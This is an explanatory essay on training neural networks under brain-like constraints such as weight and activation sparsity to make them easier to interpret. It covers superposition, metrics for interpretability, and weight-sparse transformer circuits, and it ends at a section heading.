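# Training Neural Networks Under Brain-Like Constraints to Make Them Easier to Interpret

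## Brain-like constraints and why they might make a network readable

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from a very large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts. The people who build one rarely know how those numbers produce a particular answer, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Most interpretability methods are post hoc, meaning that researchers use separate tools to study a finished network. A smaller group of researchers changes the training instead. They limit the network in ways that resemble the limits on a brain (sparse and mostly short connections, few cells firing at once, regions that specialise) and hope that a person can then follow what it computes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes some of this work as "interpretability by design". It treats readability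 as a matter of degree, since these techniques so far make a model easier to analyse but none makes it fully understandable.

### The parts of a network

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight (an adjustable number on the connection between two units), adds up the results along with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the unit's activation on that input. Papers often call a unit a neuron, after the brain cell it loosely imitates.

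Training usually begins with random weights. The network makes predictions on examples, a formula scores how wrong they are, and an optimisation procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this score, called the training loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers can add other terms to the loss, such as a penalty for large weights, and training then balances prediction error against the penalty. Many brain-like constraints work this way. Others are hard limits on the number of nonzero weights or activations, a count called L0.

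Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary units that works on each position separately. Both parts read from the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each position, and both add their results back to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

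Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention part has added its output. Because each part only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the input's own representation plus the outputs of all earlier parts, and researchers can split it up by contributor.

A single MLP unit is a natural thing to look at because the ReLU (or a similar function) acts on each unit separately. No such step singles out the individual numbers in the residual stream. If one rotated all of the stream's axes together and adjusted the weights that read from it and write to it, every number in the stream would change, but the model would compute essentially the same thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that MLP units have a "privileged basis" and the residual stream does not.

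### Why single units are hard to read

A network would be easier to interpret if each unit represented one concept. Parts of some image-recognition networks come close, with units that detect curves, for example, but such units seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. A unit like this is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single recognisable thing is called monosemantic.

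The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting their patterns of activation overlap. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about music". Networks seem to represent many features as directions, meaning patterns of activation across several units.

For example, suppose two units store three features. Feature 1 has the pattern (1, 0), feature 2 has (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 has (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these patterns point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The network stores an input by adding the arrows of the features that are present, each scaled by its strength. It reads a feature back by multiplying the two stored values by the matching numbers in that feature's pattern, adding the products and applying the ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, at strength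 1, the units hold (1, 0). The three read-outs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which matches the input exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the units hold (0.5, 0.87) and both features come back at half strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the arrows cancel, the units hold (0, 0) and the input is lost.

When the first unit is at −0.5, either feature 2 or feature 3 may be present. The second unit is zero for feature 1 and takes opposite values for features 2 and 3. The network can recover any feature that appears alone, but neither unit represents a single feature.

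Whether the triangle is the better arrangement depends on how often features appear together. If each feature appears independently on one input in twenty, with a strength anywhere between 0 and 1, the triangle's average squared error is about 0.001. The readable alternative, which gives features 1 and 2 a unit each and guesses a constant for feature 3, has an error of about 0.016. If all three features are always present, the readable version does better, with an error of about 0.08 compared with about 0.5 for the triangle.

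Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence in small networks that they trained on made-up features. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that are always present stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. For a network without the ReLU they write the loss, up to scale, as

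$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the arrow for feature $i$ and $I_i$ is the feature's importance. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their arrows overlap. Without the ReLU it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. With it, overlap between arrows that point away from each other costs nothing as long as only one feature is present, and that is why the triangle works. Overlapping features can even take part in computation. In another experiment 40 units had to compute the absolute value of 100 features. Every unit was monosemantic when the features were always present, and every one was highly polysemantic when each feature appeared on one input in a thousand.

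Researchers at three other organisations reproduced parts of these results, so the toy result is solid. It is less clear how far it applies to large models, because nobody knows the true list of features in a language model. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large models a hypothesis, and they cite work showing that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own. If that happens in practice, a constraint could remove superposition and still leave units that are hard to interpret.

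### What ordinary training leaves open

The case for brain-like constraints starts from the fact that the training loss does not depend on the order of units within a layer. Swapping two of these units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes, so the loss stays the same. The usual penalties on weights stay the same too, as Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) point out in *Seeing is Believing*. Nothing in training therefore favours placing related units near each other, and Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why ordinary networks lack the visible modules of a brain.

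Order is only part of the problem, because moving a polysemantic unit leaves it polysemantic. What a single unit means depends on how features overlap, and ordinary training rewards overlap whenever features are rare, as many are in language. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example: a language model may have learned features for researchers whose names appear in fewer than one token in a million. Giving each of them a separate unit would be a poor use of units. The residual stream can also be rotated, so even features that don't overlap need not line up with individual numbers.

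A constraint can change these incentives, as in the triangle example. Feature 2 activates both units, with absolute values of 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37. A feature with its own unit would need a total of 1. If researchers add a penalty proportional to total activation (an L1 penalty), Feature 2's pattern incurs a 37% larger penalty than a single-unit pattern, and it is no longer worth having if the penalty is strong enough. Elhage and colleagues report that an L1 penalty removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss.

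Another constraint limits the number of nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train transformers whose weights are mostly zero, so each unit can read from or write to only a few places in the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many places then uses up scarce connections. But this limit does not by itself stop two concepts from sharing a unit. In the two-unit example, features 1 and 3 could sit on the first unit with opposite signs, using one weight each. The limit on weights helps most when the network also has plenty of units.

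Overlap still lets a network behave like a larger one, so a constraint that forbids it will probably reduce capability somewhat. The alternative is to train the network without the constraint and untangle it afterwards, for example by training a second network to re-describe its activations as combinations of a much longer list of features. This doesn't harm the original network, but any overlap that training produced remains. Gao and colleagues also object that the resulting explanations may partly reflect the abstractions that the researchers chose.

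### The facts about brains, and their copies

Distance is the clearest example of a constraint borrowed from the brain. Longer connections between neurons use more energy, take up more space and delay signals more. Liu and colleagues copy this in brain-inspired modular training, which gives each unit a position and penalizes each weight in proportion to its size times the length of its connection. The order of units then matters, because swapping units to bring connected ones closer together lowers the penalty.

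Neuroscientists often suppose that the energy needed for firing also pushes the brain towards sparse codes, in which few neurons are active. Elhage and colleagues note that one would expect this if energy use rises in proportion to firing rate, or more slowly, by the same arithmetic as the comparison of 1.37 with 1 above. The matching constraint in an artificial network is activation sparsity, a penalty or cap on how many units are active for any one input.

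There is some direct evidence that an energy penalty makes units more selective. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 neurons from two macaques that were learning which pairings of a colour and a shape led to a reward. Two of the four pairings did, blue with a square and green with a diamond. Early in learning, the neurons responded to random mixtures of colour, shape and pairing. Later, the population came to represent mainly the pairing, the only thing that predicted the reward. The researchers also trained small artificial networks on the task with a penalty on activity, and those networks became selective for the pairing alone. They add that noise or the choice of starting weights could have a similar effect, so the penalty is sufficient here but may not be the only cause.

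Two other constraints copy the spatial organization of the human visual cortex. The cortex has areas that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes, and preferences also vary in an orderly way across its surface. Researchers copy this orderly variation by placing units on a grid and rewarding neighbours for similar responses, which gives the network a topography. They copy the areas by training a network to split into modules, which are groups of units with strong connections inside and weak ones outside. The brain is less neatly organized than these networks. The brain-imaging study *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* found finer clusters inside each of the face, body and scene areas, including some in the face area tuned to things other than faces.

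The last constraint is sparse connections, which weight-sparse networks use. The resemblance to brains here is mostly a coincidence, since Gao and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on how brains are wired. Their motivation is superposition, the idea that an ordinary dense model may approximate a much larger sparse one, so they try to train the sparse one directly.

### Brains are hard to read too

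That independence is useful because the appeal to biology has a weakness. Brains work under all of these constraints, and neuroscientists still find them very hard to interpret. Many cortical neurons show mixed selectivity, which the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* defines as a neuron's ability to encode a combination of internal and external variables. Mixed selectivity looks a lot like polysemanticity.

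Mixed selectivity is common. In *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, 28% of the recorded neurons in the primary visual area responded to several sources at once, as did around 32% in some higher areas. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues examined more than 14,000 units in 43 cortical regions and found that neurons rarely fall into distinct functional groups. When Columbia's Zuckerman Institute (2026) announced the journal version, co-author Stefano Fusi said that the field had for decades studied one neuron at a time, "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood". Brain cells may seem tidy and specialised partly because researchers left out those that were not.

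The mixing is only partial. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found neurons in the primate prefrontal cortex that responded only to a number, only to its place in the order or only to the decision, alongside others that combined them. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, a statistical test on two association areas rejected the even spread of response patterns that purely random mixing would predict.

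Mixing also seems useful. When neurons respond to many combinations, a cell downstream can pick out almost any rule with a simple weighted sum, which helps an animal that does not yet know which rule applies. The macaques' neurons became selective while the animals worked on a single task for many sessions. A language model, by contrast, has to handle almost any text, so I would not expect an energy penalty alone to sort its units as neatly as it did in the small networks.

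 so an energy cost alone may well not sort out its units as neatly as it did in those small networks.

Two points weaken the objection. Neuroscientists usually record a small sample of neurons and cannot see most of the connections between them, whereas researchers can inspect every weight and activation of an artificial network, so part of what makes brains hard to read does not apply to artificial networks. Mixed selectivity can also occur without superposition. Elhage and colleagues point out that a code can use every neuron to represent every input and still have no more features than neurons. Even so, a brain-like network is not necessarily readable. If a constraint helps, it does so through the particular pressure it puts on training, and researchers have to measure that effect.

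### Three goals that get run together

Papers on brain-like networks pursue at least three aims, and progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the others. The first is a network that people can read, meaning they can say what a unit responds to or trace the few connections that produce a behaviour. The second is a network whose representations resemble human judgements. Researchers might ask people how alike various pairs of pictures are, then check whether the network's activations put the same pairs close together. The third is a network that predicts brain recordings. Researchers typically fit a weighted sum of many units to the measured response at each point in the brain, then test the fit on new stimuli.

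The rotation from earlier can badly hurt the first goal without affecting the other two. If every unit in a layer is monosemantic, rotating the layer's activations turns each unit into a blend of many features. The distances between pictures stay the same, so the match with human similarity judgements does too. A weighted sum can undo the rotation, so the prediction of brain responses need not change either. Tests of this kind for the second and third goals therefore cannot distinguish a readable layer from a scrambled one.

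## Choosing a measure of interpretability and a fair comparison

A measure of readability has to depend on individual units and connections, since those are what people would read. Several measures do, but they can disagree about the same network. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed most of the weights from an image-recognition transformer and found that the remaining weights were more modular but the circuits were no smaller. Someone who tries many measures after training and reports the most favourable one can make almost any constraint look successful. Researchers should therefore choose the measure, its settings and the models for comparison before training. If the measure is also part of the training loss, they need a different one for the test, because a network can learn to score well on the first without becoming easier to read.

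### Circuit size at a fixed task loss

A circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out one behaviour, and a smaller circuit leaves less to read. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model of Python code chooses between two possible next tokens, for example whether a string should close with a single or a double quote. For each task they switched off parts of the model, fixing each part at its average activation, and searched for the smallest remainder that still reached a task loss of 0.15. At that loss the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86% ($e^{-0.15}$). They then counted the nonzero weights, or edges, in each remainder and took the geometric mean over tasks:

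$$\text{circuit size} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{20} E_t\Big)^{1/20}$$

Here $E_t$ is the number of edges for task $t$. Three circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100, whereas their ordinary average, 370, mostly reflects the largest circuit. The loss has to be the same for every model because a circuit can always be made smaller if worse performance on the task is acceptable. Measured this way, circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar training loss.

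Counting edges favours weight-sparse networks almost by construction. If 99.9% of a network's weights are zero, any group of nodes has few edges between them, even if just as many nodes take part in the behaviour. The circuits in Zhang's pruned models had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's, but slightly more nodes. It seems wise to report both edge and node counts.

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy". The nodes of a small circuit may still have several meanings, and the circuit may be hard to find without knowing the task. The four main components of their quote-closing circuit have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so a person could plausibly trace it from the weights alone. They doubt that this would work for a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose six main channels have 283 edges. The search for a circuit can also find a set of units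 that solves the task differently from the full network.

### Automated interpretability scores

Reading thousands of units by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model do it. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) sampled 100 units from each of their models. For each unit, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the text that activated the unit most. It then used only that description to classify 20 new passages by whether they activated the unit, which 10 did and 10 did not. The score is the share of passages classified correctly, averaged over the 100 units, and guessing gives 0.5.

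For example, suppose a unit responds to loud sounds, as one of theirs does, and its description is "loud noises". The language model recognises nine of the ten passages that activate the unit, but misses one about a slammed door. It correctly rejects nine of the ten passages that don't activate the unit, but accepts one about thunder. The unit scores 18/20, or 0.9.

Suppose another unit responds to loud sounds, names of months and closing quotation marks, but most strongly to loud sounds, so it gets the same description. Only four of its ten active passages mention a loud sound, and the language model finds those four. It again gets nine of the silent passages right, so the unit scores 13/20, or 0.65. Guessing would do at least this well about 13% of the time, so a single unit's score is weak evidence and researchers need to average over many units.

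The choice of passages can hide the second unit's other meanings. Korznikov and colleagues pick active passages in proportion to how strongly they activate the unit. If months and quotation marks activated the second unit only weakly, most of the active passages picked for it would mention loud sounds, and it would score nearly as well as the first.

The test above is a form of detection, and other versions give the language model a different task. In simulation, it predicts how strongly each text activates the unit, on a scale from 0 to 10. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In an example from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the unit represents the "tight end" position in American football, so the language model should accept a passage with "tight end" marked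 and reject one with "about" and "men" marked. Scores from different versions are not interchangeable, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) argues that such choices in the pipeline account for most of the variation in scores.

A scorer can also do well on fuzzing without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that simple rules based on position and counting beat language models, including Llama 3.1 70B, because the test passages contained structural clues such as a peak activation at the centre. A constraint that changed the pattern of marks could therefore raise the score without making any unit easier to describe.

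Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raise the most serious objection in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders, a common kind of second network used to separate a finished model's activity into features. In many settings, the features got similar scores whether the original transformer was trained or still had random weights. A likely reason is that a random network still passes along which word it is reading, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. A high score therefore shows that a unit has a simple description, but not that it does anything useful. Heap and colleagues recommend scoring a randomised model as a routine check.

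Researchers can also score single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers are individually interpretable, unlike the weights of dense models. It counts zeros as trivially interpretable, which is reasonable, but a model with one nonzero weight in a thousand would then score at least 99.9% before anyone examined a weight. The fraction among nonzero weights is therefore more informative.

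### Selectivity of single units

An older approach avoids descriptions and uses the labels that come with an image dataset. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, computed each unit's average activation for every class of image and then a class selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, $\mu_{-max}$ is its average for all the other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class.

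Many researchers had used selective units to explain what a network was doing, and Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need them. They added the average selectivity index to the training loss, with a coefficient whose sign determined whether training pushed units to be more or less selective. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, moderate pressure against selectivity lowered the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Stronger pressure lowered the index to 0.12 and returned accuracy to its original level, and accuracy fell below that only under still stronger pressure. A smaller network on an easier dataset lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity dropped roughly twentyfold. Pressure towards selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and the strongest setting reduced the Tiny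 ImageNet network's accuracy to about 25%.

A network could have satisfied the penalty on selectivity by spreading each class over several units, much as rotating a layer mixes its units without losing information. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. Most of the reduction in selectivity therefore did not come from spreading classes over several units.

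These experiments are evidence against selectivity as a goal, because networks did well without it and performed worse when pushed to have more. They do not test whether people find selective networks easier to interpret. A unit can also have one clear meaning without being class-selective. For example, a unit that detects wheels responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so its selectivity index is low even though a person could easily describe it. The results are not evidence against activation sparsity either, because most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs even when selectivity had been increased enough to reduce accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos also caution that they tested only image classifiers.

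### Modularity of the weight graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measure modularity from the weights alone. They treat each unit as a point and each connection as a line whose strength is the absolute value of its weight. A good division into groups keeps most of the strength inside the groups, and they score a division with the normalised cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

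$W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the strengths of all the connections at each of its units, so each term is the share of a group's connections that go outside it. Two groups that each keep 90% of their connections inside add up to a cut of 0.2. In a network with no structure, divided into 12 equal groups, about 11/12 of each group's connections lead to other groups, so the cut is about 11. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups, and their untrained multi-layer perceptrons had cuts between 10.2 and 10.4.

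Checking every possible division of the units would take far too long, so the paper uses spectral clustering. This method computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from the connections and uses them to give each unit a position, so that strongly connected units tend to lie close together. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the units by position.

Any network with very uneven weights can have a low cut by accident. Filan and colleagues therefore make 50 copies of the network with the weights shuffled within each layer, cluster those too, and count how many standard deviations the real network's cut lies below the copies' average. In one experiment with small image networks, pruning lowered the cut but not relative to the shuffled copies, so the lower cut came from having fewer weights rather than from how training had arranged them.

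The measure can still mislead when a few units are almost disconnected from the rest, because they can bring the cut close to zero. When this happened, Filan and colleagues retrained the network. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten also changes the cut, but not what the network computes. Filan and colleagues normalise the weights when they train networks to be modular. The larger limitation is that the weights do not show what the groups do. Pruning doubled or nearly quadrupled the modularity of Zhang's transformer relative to shuffled copies, but its circuits did not become correspondingly simpler.

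### Tests with human subjects

Readability depends on people, so the most direct way to measure it is to test them. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it weakly. Participants then picked which of two new images activates the unit more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%. Across nine image-recognition networks, 767 units and more than 130,000 responses, scores were around 80% when the examples were photographs. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest in the comparison.

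The 80% figure depends on easy questions, because the two new images were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. When the researchers retested two networks with slightly less extreme images (the 99th percentile of activation), accuracy dropped sharply for both. People could recognise what activates a unit most but had a poor idea of how it behaves otherwise. Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit activates and how well people understood it. This is only mild evidence against activation sparsity as a route to readability, since none of these networks had trained under a sparsity constraint.

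The later paper *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) identified a flaw in the two-choice test. It replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little information about what the unit detects. Participants should then have scored about 50% by guessing, but they chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because they could rule out the wrong image using the weakly activating examples. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, 83% against 80%. Measured from each network's own baseline, however, ViT-B/32 did better, at about 27 points above compared with about 23 for ResNet-50.

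Colin and colleagues replaced the choice task with two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. Participants either click where they expect a feature to respond in a new image or describe the feature in their own words. In tests of six vision transformers with 377 participants, an ordinary supervised network scored 86 out of 100 on the clicking task, while DINOv2, a newer general-purpose network, scored 71. Participants were nevertheless most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, so asking people whether they understand a feature is a poor substitute for testing them.

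Networks whose features responded to small, focused regions of an image were easier to understand, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between focus and clicking scores. This fits the idea behind activation sparsity better than Zimmermann and colleagues' result does, but it comes from only six networks. The features Colin and colleagues tested were also from sparse autoencoders, not the networks' own units. A study of a brain-like constraint would need to show people the units themselves, since the aim is to make those units readable without a second network.

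Money and participants' time limit all of these tests. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that covering the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000. In the user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people spent an average of 25 minutes on just two units. A reasonable compromise is to score many units automatically and test people on a random sample of those units.

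### Three dense models to compare against

A score is hard to interpret without the score of an ordinary model. Researchers can compare against three ordinary models, each of which rules out a different mistake. One is a loss-matched dense model, which predicts as well as the model being tested. It is needed because a model that predicts badly may look simple only because it does less. Korznikov and colleagues' main sparse model has 8,192 MLP units per layer, with at most 8 of them active at a time. It scored 0.866 on their automated test, while a dense model with 1,024 units per layer and the same validation loss scored 0.605.

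That comparison does not show whether the improvement came from sparsity or from having eight times as many units, which would reduce the need for superposition. The width-matched dense model, with 8,192 units per layer and no limit on how many are active, scored 0.667, so most of the gain came from the limit. Width may have helped a little, but the 95% intervals of the two dense scores overlap (0.55 to 0.65 and 0.61 to 0.72). The loss-matched model is still needed, because the width-matched one predicts better than the sparse model. Korznikov and colleagues trained every model from the same random seed, so these intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

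When researchers constrain a network that has already finished training, they need to compare it with a dense model that received the same finetuning. Removing weights lowers accuracy, so they usually train the network further to recover it, and this finetuning itself changes the units. Zhang measured how well the units that matter most for a class separate it from other classes, on a scale from 0.5 to 1. The original model scored 0.853, a dense copy finetuned without pruning scored 0.773, and the pruned and finetuned model scored 0.791. Finetuning therefore caused the drop, and pruning slightly offset it. Without the dense copy, pruning would have appeared to make the units less selective. In a second transformer, finetuning also lowered the score, but pruning lowered it further, so the direction of pruning's effect varies between models.

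## Training a network with few nonzero weights

Because Zhang pruned a finished network, finetuning complicated the comparison. Gao and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI avoid this problem by limiting the number of nonzero weights during training, so the network learns its task and its small set of connections together.

Limiting the number of nonzero weights limits the connections between a network's units. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes a network as circuit-sparse when most of its features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity guarantees this if each unit, and each number in the residual stream, counts as a feature. It also rules out interference weights, which are connections between unrelated features that exist only because the features overlap. But if a unit still mixes several features, having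 few connections between units doesn't guarantee few connections between features.

### The training procedure

The model is a transformer similar to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Most versions have 8 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 numbers and a context of 256 tokens. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code written by two larger models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. About 10 billion tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to the full range of Python. The simple code should make clear circuits easier to find in a small model. The researchers did not test how much it matters, so circuits might be less clear in models trained on ordinary code.

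Each training step begins with an update from AdamW, a standard optimisation procedure that changes every weight according to running averages of how the loss has responded to it. The researchers then keep only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix, the table of weights between one set of units and the next, and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights.

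For example, suppose a matrix may keep three of its nine weights, and each row holds the incoming weights of one unit:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0&0\\0&-0.70&0\\0&0&0.12\end{pmatrix}\xrightarrow{\text{AdamW}}\begin{pmatrix}0.85&0.02&-0.03\\0.01&-0.74&0.08\\0.02&-0.01&0.06\end{pmatrix}\xrightarrow{\text{keep 3}}\begin{pmatrix}0.85&0&0\\0&-0.74&0.08\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

AdamW makes all nine weights nonzero, and the cut leaves 0.85, −0.74 and 0.08. The weight that started at 0.12 shrinks to 0.06 and is set to zero, while a weight that started at zero grows to 0.08 and replaces it. AdamW computes a change for every weight, including those at zero, so the set of connections can keep changing during training.

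The third unit in the example now has no inputs, which makes it useless. To make this less likely, Gao and colleagues do not zero a weight if that would leave a unit with fewer than four nonzero weights. In the example, a minimum of one would also keep the 0.06 weight. They came to doubt this rule because it raises the training loss and may preserve irrelevant units.

A model that starts out very sparse trains poorly, so training begins with a dense model, and the limit on nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training. A quarter of the way through training, about half the weights can still be nonzero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The largest and sparsest models do better when the limit falls over 80% of training.

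Sparser models also need larger training steps. The researchers therefore multiply the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights allowed at that point in training. Going from a dense model to one with 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero raises the learning rate by a factor of about 32 compared with the usual schedule. Without this adjustment, gradually reducing the number of nonzero weights brought no benefit. They also limit the size of the gradient, which AdamW uses to update each weight, because training is otherwise unstable.

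The method makes activations mildly sparse. At each stage inside the attention and MLP parts, the model keeps the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. This restricts what each part reads from and writes to the residual stream, but not the stream itself. The model rescales the stream only by dividing, because the usual method also subtracts the average, which would turn zeros into other numbers.

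One component, a table that adjusts the prediction for the next token based only on the current token, stays dense. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but it is easy to interpret because each entry describes how likely one token is to follow another. The table also keeps the sparse weights from having to store this information.

Gao and colleagues also tried making the network sparse with a penalty that approximates the number of nonzero weights and is smooth, so it can be added to the training loss. On a small language task, this gave a slightly higher loss than keeping the largest weights did at every level of sparsity.

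### Circuit size against capability

Another of the 20 tasks is to decide from a file's name alone whether code should open the file for reading or writing, and another is to complete a line that swaps two variables. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison of circuit sizes at a range of target losses, and the 16-fold difference held throughout.

They also ran the reverse test, fixing only the circuit's nodes at their average activations and leaving the rest of the network intact. This severely damaged performance on the task, so by this test the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. Drori, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), largely reproduced the difference in size on language tasks but found that the search for a circuit can return one that the full model does not use.

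Weight sparsity makes a model predict less well, by an amount that depends on the model's size. Gao and colleagues plotted each model's training loss against its average circuit size, where lower is better for both. Among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights have smaller circuits but higher loss, and together they trace a curve. Wider models with the same number of layers lie on a better curve. If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed while the model grows, both loss and circuit size fall.

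With a fixed number of nonzero weights, doubling a model's width doubles the number of units, so each unit has half as many connections on average. It also roughly quadruples the number of positions in each matrix. Specifying where each nonzero weight sits then takes about two more bits, so the choice of positions can hold more of what the model has learned.

Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability.

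Part of this trade-off comes from the measure, because counting edges favours sparse models, and a different test gave a different result. The researchers restricted each node in a circuit to two values and measured the task loss again. If a node works as an on/off switch, a person needs to explain when it is on but not how strongly. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights tended to do better, although the results were noisy. But at a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights did better, which is the opposite of the result for circuit size. Perhaps a node with very few connections has to carry more information in the strength of its activation.

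### How the model closes a quotation

Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand and spent about a day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, so the results come from the more favourable of the 20 tasks.

A node in these circuits is an MLP unit, one channel of an attention head, or one number in the residual stream at the point where a part of the model reads or writes it. A unit that reads one number and writes another therefore accounts for three nodes and two edges. The circuit that closes quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues say their circuits are often simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard.

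The circuit uses one attention head. At each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of every token so far, then applies a softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each product and divides by the total. This turns the products into weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight going to any product well above the others. The head's output is the average of the values under these weights.

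The first MLP layer writes two signals at the token that opens the string. One, which Gao and colleagues call the "quote detector", is positive for both single and double quotation marks. The other, the "quote type classifier", is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value, and its query is roughly the same at the end of every string.

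Suppose the query is 4, and the key is 2 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The products are 8 and 0, and raising $e$ to these powers gives about 2,981 and 1. The share of attention on the quotation mark is

$$\frac{2981}{2981+20}\approx 0.993$$

If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about 0.99 after a double mark and −0.99 after a single one. A positive output makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative output makes a closing single mark more likely. The model thus stores the type of the earlier mark and uses it to predict the closing one.

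The researchers checked the claim about the query on all the training data, not only on this task. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. A constant reproduces about 82% of what the query contributes, so the description is good but not exact. They also found that, across the training data, one of the nodes the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. They acknowledge that they picked this node because it is unusually clean.

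### Predicting errors from the bracket circuit

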